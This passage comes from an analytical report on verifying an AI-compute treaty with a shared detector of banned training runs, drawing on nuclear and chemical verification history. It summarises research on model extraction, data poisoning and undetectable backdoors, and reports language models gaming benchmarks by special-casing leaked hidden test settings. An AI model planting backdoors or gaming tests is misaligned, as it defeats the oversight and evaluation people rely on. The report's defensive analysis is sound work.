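In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) made such copies from labels alone. They copied small networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. Every copy agreed with the original on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments on larger networks, including LeNet-5, an early image-recognition design. Some parts of a network may be impossible to recover however many questions the attacker asks,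 according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). But those parts hardly ever affect the answers, so the attacker can still make a nearly equivalent copy.

Ito and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any input. The two states would know the design because they agreed on it. But they could restrict the inputs by accepting only readings that came directly from the treaty's own meters, which would leave the inspecting side little control over what it could submit.

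The inspected side would have more control, because it decides what its chips do. It could run lawful jobs that made their power use swing by chosen amounts and see which ones led to a complaint. In a search like the one above, though, perhaps half the tests would set off an alarm, and repeated alarms would attract the inspections the state wanted to avoid.

Fewer verdicts would also limit the leak. Hourly verdicts on one building would reveal up to 8,760 bits a year, and monthly ones only 12. But with monthly verdicts, a violation might continue for a month before anyone learned of it. The detector should also report only yes or no, without a confidence score, since Ito and colleagues note that labels alone reveal strictly less.

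Adding random errors to the verdicts is less attractive, because the detector would have to be wrong about 27 percent of the time to guarantee $\varepsilon = 1$ for each verdict.

### Who may hold the weights

Limits on queries work only if neither state has its own copy of the detector. A rival that has the weights can query the detector millions of times in private, try to reconstruct the training recordings, and search for violations the detector misses. Giving each state a copy is reasonable only when the signature is public and noise protects the individual recordings. Each state could then run the detector wherever it liked and check for itself how it works.

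If the signature is secret, the states have to keep the weights in sealed rooms or split them using multi-party computation, despite the extra cost and delay. A neutral country could hold the weights instead, but each state would have to trust it to resist bribery, hacking and pressure from the other.

Keeping the weights locked up at first would be safer, because the states can release them later but cannot take them back. If someone discovers a better attack in 2030, the states could stop a sealed detector from answering questions until they had dealt with the attack, but they could do nothing about copies of the weights made in 2027.

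## Whether either side can trust the other's examples

Locking up the detector and its training data protects each state's secrets, but it also prevents either state from checking its rival's recordings for errors or tricks. Before a state accepts the detector's verdicts, it needs some other reason to believe that those recordings are genuine, correctly labelled and reasonably complete.

### What a dishonest supplier could gain

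A state that plans to cheat wants the detector to miss its own violations. Even a state that plans to obey might want a detector that flags its rival's lawful work, since each false alarm could justify an inspection or a delay.

A deliberately crude detector shows how training data could achieve either aim. It raises an alarm when a building's power swings by more than a threshold, which the states set halfway between the average swing in the lawful recordings and the average in the banned ones. States A and B each supply half of the lawful recordings and half of the banned ones. Power swings by 4 percent during ordinary lawful work and by 12 percent during an undisguised banned run. State A also knows a disguise that cuts a banned run's swing to 7 percent, and State B has an unusual but lawful program with a swing of 6.5 percent.

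| What State A supplies | Average of "lawful" recordings | Average of "banned" recordings | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recordings, with the disguise as its banned half | 4% | 9.5% | 6.75% | Catches the disguise and passes B's program |
| Honest recordings without the disguise | 4% | 12% | 8% | Misses the disguise |
| Banned runs labelled lawful | 8% | 12% | 10% | Misses the disguise and some cruder ones |
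| Lawful work labelled banned | 4% | 8% | 6% | Reports B's lawful program |

The last two rows involve false records, which a rerun in a sealed room could expose. The checkers would need their own equipment, as the falsified measurements in Field Test 34 showed.

The second row is harder to deal with because State A's recordings are all real and correctly labeled, so a rerun would confirm them. State B could discover the gap only by thinking of the disguise itself or by catching State A using it. Even then, State A could say that its engineers invented the disguise later, or that its lawyers feared supplying it would amount to a confession. A treaty could hardly punish this omission the way it can punish a forged record.

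The states could reduce omission by letting the rival pick the training examples from hashed records, as it picks evidence in Cankaya's sealed room. If the supplier withheld an example the rival had picked, it would fail to produce a record that matched the hash, so an omission would be as visible as a forgery. This would cover only work the supplier had already done on monitored machines, because a disguise it has only planned, or has tried only on hidden chips, has no hash.

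### Poisoned data and backdoors

The mislabelled recordings in the table make the detector worse overall, so an ordinary test would probably expose the damage. A more careful cheater would keep the detector accurate on everything except one signal that the cheater controls. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. One way to plant it is poisoning, or supplying training data designed to make the detector err in the supplier's favour.

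Adding plenty of honest data does not necessarily dilute the poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

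Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished models further. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Additional training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors, but slowly.

The figure of 250 probably doesn't carry over to a small detector that reads power meters, which is very different from a language model. But State B may not be able to protect itself by adding more honest recordings. The attackers in these experiments needed only a tiny fraction of the training data, and under a treaty State A might supply half of it.

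Screening the data for anything suspicious may not be enough. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data can create a backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data, even if the poisoned data has little effect on its own.

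State B could instead examine the finished detector for a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can be hopeless. They gave two constructions:

- The first can put a backdoor in any classifier, using the mathematics of digital signatures. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the doctored classifier and the original disagree. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any input to get the answer they want.
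- The second works only for certain simple kinds of network, but it defeats a much stronger examiner. Even with the complete network and all its training data, the examiner has no practical way to tell whether it contains a backdoor.

Like much of modern cryptography, both proofs rest on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

The theorem is about a dishonest trainer, so it need not rule out a shared detector. In the second construction, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Two states that train their detector together can prevent this with a joint coin flip, one of the remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. If both states' computers must also produce identical detectors, neither state can substitute altered weights. A state could still try to plant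 a backdoor by poisoning the data, but the 2022 paper suggests that such backdoors would probably be detectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) limits the threat further by showing that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods require the true rule to have a regular structure that lets the defender work out the right answer for one input from the model's answers to others. Nobody has shown that the rule for telling training from other work using power-meter readings has such a structure.

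In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training program can learn the secret rule from those labels. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same program and learn the rule too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

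In a treaty, the defender's main difficulty would be getting those examples. The poisoned recordings would be in the sealed room with all the others, so the secrecy meant for honest suppliers would also protect a poisoner. But if State B later caught State A passing off a banned run with a suspicious signal, it could demand that State A bring back the original files to be checked against their hashes and searched. The proof also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has crafted around the secret rule.

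### Soviet tests measured by Nevada's rocks

A detector can flag a compliant state as a violator even when nobody has falsified the examples. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each planned to check the other's compliance using seismometers outside that country.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists turned ground motion into a yield. They first measured the P waves, the compression waves that usually arrive first, at many stations. Each station's reading gave a magnitude,

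$$m_b = \log_{10}\left(\frac{A}{T}\right) + C$$

where $A$ is the size of the largest wave in nanometres, $T$ is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and $C$ corrects for distance. After averaging the stations, they converted the magnitude into a yield $Y$ in kilotons with a formula fitted to past explosions:

$$m_b = a + b\,\log_{10} Y + \text{bias correction}$$

The detector's labelled examples were past American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under both sites is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits the waves strongly. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. The United States had clear warning of this in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave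 a yield of 300 kilotons.

The bias correction was meant to allow for the difference, and small errors in it had large effects. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula for large explosions:

$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,m_b - 4.95$$

After the limit took effect in 1976, the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2. Subtracting different corrections from that magnitude before applying the formula gives very different yield estimates.

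| Correction for the Soviet site | Corrected magnitude | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American value from 1977 | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, which fitted the other Soviet site, in the Arctic | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Kazakhstan | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

The official correction produced yield estimates for Soviet tests about twice as high as the correction that Evernden and Marsh thought was right. Even with their correction, the estimates for the five largest tests were 155 to 195 kilotons. They suspected that a detail of the rock or the formula explained the excess over 150 kilotons, partly because testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage.

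Evidence from surface waves, a different kind of wave, supported them. These waves travel through the Earth's outer layers and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Sykes and Cifuentes found from them that the seven largest Soviet tests were all close to 150 kilotons (*Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, 1984).

### From a bad correction to charges of cheating

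According to van der Vink and Paine, the U.S. Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit as soon as the two countries started observing the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow firmly rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the evidence suggested. The panel wanted to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests, so it accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

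Between 1981 and 1990, the U.S. government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted this. Its 1988 report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, whose best yield estimates might exceed the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Both results were consistent with each country testing up to 150 kilotons and the measurements scattering around the true yields.

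Officials also misread the uncertainty. They described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test has less than a one in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or below, and a state planning one can't control the error. Yet a Defense Department witness told Congress that, because of this uncertainty, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. In 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency went further, telling Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

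van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which was setting up seismic stations with Soviet scientists. Nor is their technical case independent of the Office of Technology Assessment's, because van der Vink directed that study. But Evernden and Marsh report that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had also found no evidence of Soviet cheating, and a laboratory that designed and tested warheads had little reason to favour that answer.

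A government can get the error it wants from a shared detector by choosing how to calibrate it. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the institutions judging whether the United States could verify a stricter treaty were the ones that opposed it.

### The promised calibration data

Knowing the yields of some Soviet explosions would have settled the argument, and the treaty had promised that information. Its 1974 *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required each country to give the yield, date, time, depth and location of two tests from each geologically distinct area. The yields had to be as near as possible to 150 kilotons and no lower than 15. Each country also had to describe the rock and confine its weapons tests to declared sites. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a document in the Ford Presidential Library, notes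 that this exchange would be the first time either power gave the other data from its weapons tests.

The exchange was to take place when the countries ratified the treaty. The United States delayed ratification, and some senators objected that the country couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data that would have improved the measurements were therefore unavailable until June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

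The data might not have ended the argument anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the declared yields, and that many experts doubted the value of unchecked ones. If the Soviet Union had declared a 150-kiloton test as 100 kilotons, a formula fitted to that figure would have made every later test at the site look a third smaller than it was, so a 225-kiloton test would have passed as 150.

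A state might also mislead its rival while declaring accurate yields. The strength of the waves depends partly on how well the surrounding rock picks up the energy of the blast. A state could declare two explosions in rock that picks it up well, then carry out its larger tests in rock that does not. Those tests would look smaller than they were. The geological data that the protocol required would have made this harder, but the supplier would still have chosen the examples.

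### Measuring together in 1988

The two governments solved the problem of unchecked labels in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there.

The American method, called CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The Reagan administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

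Seismologists estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from distant readings. The uncertainty was a factor of 1.62 at 95 percent confidence, so the true yield could have been anywhere from 70 to 183 kilotons, which doesn't rule out a breach of the limit. An on-site measurement of 113 kilotons, accurate to a factor of 1.3, would have narrowed the range to between 87 and 147 kilotons. The explosion could then serve as a calibration example whose label did not depend on the Soviet government's word.

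The Nevada half of the experiment embarrassed the Americans because their own cables apparently showed them violating the treaty. The cables measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The State Department said the explosion complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, and reported that the distant seismometers the Americans had called unreliable measured 140 kilotons. Any instrument will place some tests near a limit on the wrong side of it, and both governments treated this reading as that kind of error. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

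The host can still influence an on-site measurement. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons for explosions near the limit. Putting the bomb at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The visitors therefore have to check how the host has set up the explosion, which brings them close to the weapon.

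The host need not admit inspectors every time. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that distant seismometers could be about as accurate as the cables once on-site measurements had calibrated a test site. In the running case, the states could likewise run a few training jobs in each other's data centres. Inspectors would load an agreed program, and both sides' meters would record the jobs. The states would then have correctly labelled examples from the right machines after a short period of intrusion. The host could still make the jobs unrepresentative, for instance by running them on its oldest chips.

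Secrecy can also stop outsiders from checking jointly measured data. The U.S. government refused to release the yields of the jointly measured Soviet explosion and five earlier ones, although the Soviet Union had apparently agreed to their release. Outside scientists could make a check only after a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had recorded suitable waves from four of the recent tests, and all four readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

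### Reference data from rival laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites around the world, has made outside review of examples routine. Its inspectors' main instrument separates a sample into its compounds, breaks up the molecules of each and records the masses of the pieces. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, identifies the compound. To recognise a banned chemical, inspectors need a reference spectrum from a known sample of it. According to the OPCW, its database covers more than 5,000 compounds, with data from its own laboratory and approved laboratories in many countries.

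The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) describe how the organisation decides what to accept:

1. A laboratory submits a spectrum with the compound's name and structure and details of the instrument. It must normally also report how long the compound takes to pass through the instrument, which gives a second way to identify it.
2. At least three specialists in the technique review the data and comment in writing. They may accept it, accept it with small corrections, reject it or postpone a decision.
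3. The specialists discuss any differences and must reach a consensus. If fewer than three approve in writing, the data cannot go in.
4. The OPCW's Director-General proposes the approved data to the Executive Council, on which member governments sit, and the Council decides.

If someone later finds evidence that an entry is wrong, the specialists review it again. They can drop the worse entry if the database has several for that compound. If it has only one, a laboratory should remeasure the compound as a priority.

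A forged spectrum would be hard to get past the reviewers. The pieces a molecule breaks into depend on its structure, so specialists can tell whether a pattern makes chemical sense and compare it with those of similar compounds. For data reviewed outside the regular meetings, the laboratory must explain every important piece. Other laboratories can also make the compound and measure it again, which is probably the best protection. The supplier may leave out the sample's purity and source, so the reviewers judge the measurement more than its history.

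None of this helps if nobody submits a chemical's spectrum. The OPCW warns that its database might lack the chemical a site is making. A state that had secretly developed a new chemical weapon would have the best reference sample and the strongest reason to withhold it.

The missing entry matters most when the instrument runs in restricted mode, which some companies require to protect trade secrets. Inspectors can normally compare a sample with large commercial libraries of spectra as well as the OPCW's own database. In restricted mode they cannot use the commercial libraries, and the OPCW acknowledges that its chemists may then be unable to identify everything in the sample. Much like an information barrier, this mode keeps the company's recipes private, but a banned compound that is missing from the OPCW's database may remain unidentified even if its spectrum is clear.

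The inspected state gets some protection against a false accusation. Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, give the state one, use two on site and keep five. If the case needs further analysis, the reserved portions go to at least two independent laboratories, which must pass yearly proficiency tests. The state can have its own portion analysed and dispute the result.

This system is harder to apply to training runs. A compound has the same spectrum everywhere, so a neutral laboratory can reproduce it. A power recording depends on the chips, the program and the building, and the supplier may be the only one with all three. Outside reviewers could still check whether the energy used was plausible for the number of chips, or whether the same recording appeared twice under different labels. To confirm what was running, they would have to see the state's code or rerun it in a sealed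 room, which would make them another possible source of leaks.

### Comparing separate detectors

Two states that don't trust each other's examples could each train a detector on their own examples, then run both detectors on the same readings. Poisoned data from State A would affect only State A's detector, so the two detectors should disagree about the readings State A wanted misclassified. Neither state would have to give its rival any training data.

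The two sides would need a rule for combining the detectors' verdicts. Suppose each detector misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of lawful jobs, and that their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 10% | 3% |
| Report a violation if either detector does | 1% | 5.9% |
| Report a violation only if both do | 19% | 0.09% |

A dishonest state could exploit either rule for combining verdicts. If one detector's report is enough to establish a violation, State A can build a detector that lets it accuse State B whenever it likes. If both detectors must agree, State A can build one that never reports State A's violations. The states would do better to investigate disagreements, for example by rerunning the job in a sealed room. Even honest detectors with these error rates would disagree about nearly 6 percent of lawful jobs,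 so the states would have to limit how many reruns either could demand.

The table also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which they may not be. The test-ban experts faced the same issue when they combined different seismic methods. If each of $Z$ methods is accurate to within a factor $K$ and their random errors are independent, van der Vink and Paine give the combined factor as

$$F = e^{\,\ln K/\sqrt{Z}}$$

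Combining two methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives a factor of 1.5. This reduces only random error. A hundred more P-wave readings would have had the same Nevada bias. Surface waves revealed the bias because they travelled through the rock by a different route.

A second detector helps most if it relies on different evidence. One could monitor the power supply and the other the network cables, so a disguise would have to work against both. Two power detectors trained on the same public recordings would probably miss the same disguises, so their agreement would add little evidence. If State A has kept its best disguise secret, State B's detector has never trained on it, and State A can make sure its own detector doesn't flag it.

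The states can also look for poisoned examples by comparing detectors. In a sealed room, they could train one detector on each state's examples and a third on all of them, then test whether adding State A's examples makes the detector worse at judging State B's. A large drop in accuracy would justify checking the labels, but it would not prove bad faith. An honest state with different chips or buildings could cause the same drop, as honest data from Nevada did in Kazakhstan.

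### Whether a warhead template is genuine

Warhead inspectors face this problem in its simplest form, because they may compare every later object with a single reference. If a state supplies a fake as its template, a perfect instrument will pass every matching fake and reject every real warhead. The zero-knowledge protocol described earlier has the same limitation, since it shows only that two objects match.

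Attribute tests are little help, because a plain lump of the right metal can pass them. The object's history is better evidence. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. If the inspectors choose one of those missiles at short notice and never lose sight of its warhead until they have measured it, the state has little chance to substitute a fake. This assurance is harder to get for warheads in storage, where they don't deter attack, and for retired designs that no missile still carries.

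Random selection is useful because the host doesn't know in advance which objects have to be real. Suppose 10 percent of the objects in a large stock are fakes. A single random pick is genuine nine times in ten. The chance that $n$ picks include at least one fake is

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

For 22 picks this is 90.2 percent. A host can make the fakes rarer, and the inspectors then need many more picks.

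| Share of fakes | Random picks needed for a 90 percent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

A small stock helps only slightly. If ten of 100 objects are fakes, the inspectors still need to pick 20, a fifth of the stock.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every fake they pick. In Field Test 34, teams with X-ray plates recognised 62 percent of fakes. At that rate, inspectors would need 36 picks for a 90 percent chance of exposing a fake, and they would wrongly reject one or two real warheads. Teams that saw only the outside recognised 3 percent, so they would need 767 picks and would wrongly reject about 100 real warheads. The host would presumably use whichever fake was hardest to recognise, so even these numbers are optimistic.

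Inspectors have to open an object to be sure it isn't a fake, and every object they open reveals secrets. The first probably reveals the most, because warheads of one type share a design. Later ones still reveal things such as how much the weapons vary, how they have aged or what repairs they have needed. Opening 22 would give a rival a fairly good survey of the stockpile.

The states could instead open one or two of the warheads picked and compare the rest with them using an information barrier. Checking all 22 would then reveal little more than opening the first, provided that the barrier worked and every warhead in the stock was of the same type. With five types, they would have to open at least five warheads.

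A training recording can be checked by rerunning the job, much as a warhead can be checked by opening it. Computers in a sealed room could rerun jobs without showing them to anyone, so a state could allow many more checks than it could with warheads. If 10 percent of a state's labels were false, rerunning 22 randomly chosen jobs would probably reveal at least one. If the state had falsified only 1 percent, the same chance of detection would require 230 reruns, and some of those jobs might have occupied thousands of chips for weeks. The computers could limit reruns of the longest jobs to short, randomly chosen stretches.

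## Testing the detector without giving away the test

After reruns confirm that the labels are right, the states still have to measure how often the detector misses a violation. This requires many examples, which at least one of the states wants to keep secret.

### How many examples a test needs

If a detector misses a share $p$ of violations, the chance that it catches $n$ independent ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no misses can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5 percent. The limit is where

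$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a limit of 1 percent, this gives the figure of about 300 violations mentioned earlier.

A test that allows no misses also rejects some good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one of 300 violations. The states could allow a few misses, but they would then need a larger test.

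| Misses allowed | Independent violations needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Several recordings of one run are weaker evidence than the same number from separate runs, because a detector that catches one five-minute stretch will probably catch the next. When a test has $m$ recordings of each run and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, statisticians divide the total number of recordings by $1+(m-1)\rho$ to estimate how many independent violations they are worth. If a test has ten recordings of each of 30 runs and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 recordings are worth about 55 independent violations, which can only show that the miss rate is below about 5.5 percent. If all ten recordings of each run give the same result, the 300 are worth 30.

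The test also needs lawful examples, because a low false-alarm rate can still swamp the true reports. If a share $v$ of cases are violations and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{v(1-p)}{v(1-p)+(1-v)f}$$

Suppose the detector gives a daily verdict on each of 500 data-centre halls, or 182,500 verdicts a year, and one hall spends 30 days on a banned run. If the detector misses 1 percent of violating days and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of lawful ones, it will raise about 30 true alarms and 912 false ones, so only about 3 percent of its alarms will be true. Thirty alarms in a row at one hall would stand out if false alarms were random, but a lawful program that triggers the detector once may trigger it every day.

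For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 6,100. To show that it had fallen that far, the states would have to test about 18,400 independent lawful days without a false alarm. The 500 halls produce that many days in just over five weeks, but many of those days would be nearly identical and so not independent, and the states would have to be sure that no hall was cheating at the time.

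### Who may see what

Developers who know what is in a test can fit a detector to it, sometimes without meaning to. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading language models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping each version that scored better on a set of known settings. Nobody asked the models to game the test. Of the 53 programs that got faster on the known settings, 16 were no faster on a setting held back until the end. One ran eight times as fast as the original on the known settings but slower than it on the hidden one.

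Three of the task descriptions accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and some models wrote a special branch of code for it. Those programs passed the hidden test easily. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, the special branches disappeared. Gallego recommends hidden tests that vary in ways nobody can list in advance, because a developer can prepare for every item on a short list.

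Benchmarks, the published tests of AI models, have the same problem on a much larger scale. *NitiBench+* (2026) cites a study that made a private version of a public arithmetic test and found that several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leakage of benchmarks into training data has recently worsened sharply.

Even if the test stays secret, anyone who has the detector can search in private for violations it misses. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers open-source DNA screening software, which anyone can run and presumably also probe for gaps. Another developer, SecureDNA, instead keeps its list of dangerous sequences secret.

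A state that sees neither the test nor the detector has little reason to believe the score. If State B announces that the detector caught all 299 violations in the test, State A may suspect that the violations were easy or that B chose them after seeing the results.

Under a treaty, a state can use the test to check its own plans, a problem that ordinary benchmarks don't have. State A could submit its best disguise as a test example and learn from the result whether it works. Releasing only the total number of misses doesn't fully prevent this, because A could fill its half of the test with variations on one disguise. The states could limit this by drawing the examples at random from a larger collection and releasing only whether the detector passed.

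### Private benchmarking

Private benchmarking runs a model on a test in a protected setting and releases only the score. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that offers five ways to do this. Three require trust in whoever runs the test, which can be the model's owner, the test's owner, or a third party that receives both the model and the test. The other two use a hardware enclave or cryptographic multi-party computation.

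They measured what the protection costs on an Nvidia H100 chip:

| Model and test | Trusted third party | Enclave | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 1,821 examples | 0.0014 seconds each | 0.0016 seconds each | 1.3 seconds each |
| Llama 2 7B, 5,153 examples | 0.053 seconds each | 0.054 seconds each | 12.3 seconds each |

The Llama test with cryptography also required the computers to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. But a detector for meter readings could be smaller than BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters. Even at BERT's speed, two states could test it on 300 violations in under seven minutes and on 18,400 lawful days in about seven hours. So they would not need an enclave or a third party to test a small detector.

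Rajore and colleagues note that the fastest cryptographic systems assume that both sides run the agreed code faithfully. Hostile states would have to use one of the existing versions that don't make this assumption.

A secret test can also be of poor quality. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner first commit to every example, much as states in Cankaya's work commit to records by handing over hashes. An auditor then inspects a random sample. If 5 percent or more of the test were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 100 examples would be at most $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent. The owner might still show the auditor a good test and use a poor one later, so the evaluation must check the test against the same commitments. The audit reveals 100 examples, which is a large loss of secrecy if the test has only 300. Where a program can judge an example's quality, the computers can also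 run the audit in secret and report only the result.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) describes using an enclave to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another organisation's secret questions. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A pilot two years earlier had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

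Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets. In the design by Trask and colleagues, hidden code may call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. They couldn't fully apply this rule to Gemini, because replacing Google's own functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

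AVERI therefore had to trust Google a good deal. Google had written the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, owned the computers, and ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's statement about its software. Outsiders couldn't rebuild that software exactly to check it. AVERI also had to trust the chip makers. Such trust may be reasonable between a company and a nonprofit, but the arrangement resembles Field Test 34, where the hosts ran the instruments and falsified the results. Rivals would do better to run the test in a sealed room with a computer from each side.

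Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. Under a treaty, a state could do this to stop a test it disliked, so the states would need a rule for interrupted tests. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the computing does, and the difference would probably be even larger for governments.

### Publishing only hashed answers

To keep a test of dangerous knowledge from teaching that knowledge, Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions with hashes of the answers:

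1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. They hash each answer together with its question and send an auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts gave matching hashes. The auditor can therefore check that they agree without learning the answers.
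4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can hash a model's answers and count the matches.

The method requires no protected room, and developers can test their models without showing them to anyone. Its weakness is that anyone can hash a list of likely answers and look for a match. To slow down this guessing, Bricman uses a hash formula that takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute to compute. Each hash also includes the question, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

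This only increases the computation needed to guess. Trying 10,000 candidate chemicals would take a week on one core but ten minutes on a thousand. Even a language model that seldom gets the answer right on the first attempt could rank the candidates so that the attacker tries the most likely ones first. Bricman acknowledges this and argues that the aim is to make the attack less attractive than other ways of getting the knowledge.

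The method fails almost completely for a shared detector. Each answer is either "violation" or "lawful", so an attacker needs at most two guesses. The questions would also have to be public, and in the running case the question is the secret meter recording. Hashes are still useful for fixing the labels before a test. If the supplier hashes each label with a long random number and keeps that number secret, nobody can guess the label from the hash. The supplier can reveal the number afterwards to prove that the label hasn't changed.

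Hashed answers could suit a treaty that limits what AI models know about weapons. But an inspected state might train its model to answer questions about weapons wrongly, and Bricman's protocol cannot detect that.

### Blind samples

Rival governments already take blind tests together in the yearly proficiency tests for laboratories that analyse suspicious samples for the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate.

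One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to evaluate the results. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) explains that the preparing laboratory chooses which chemicals to add and often adds distractions such as diesel fuel. The participants have to work out what the samples contain and support each identification with at least two techniques. Laboratories take turns preparing the samples. A Swiss laboratory did it for the 55th test (OPCW, 2024) and a South Korean one for the 58th.

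The OPCW (2026) published the results of the 58th test in March. The samples contained seven scored chemicals. Of the 25 graded laboratories, 12 correctly identified all seven with enough evidence and received an A. They included laboratories from the United States, Russia, China, Iran and the United Kingdom. Eight laboratories received a B for identifying six chemicals, three received a C and two received a D. The OPCW named the seven chemicals in the same document because the test was over.

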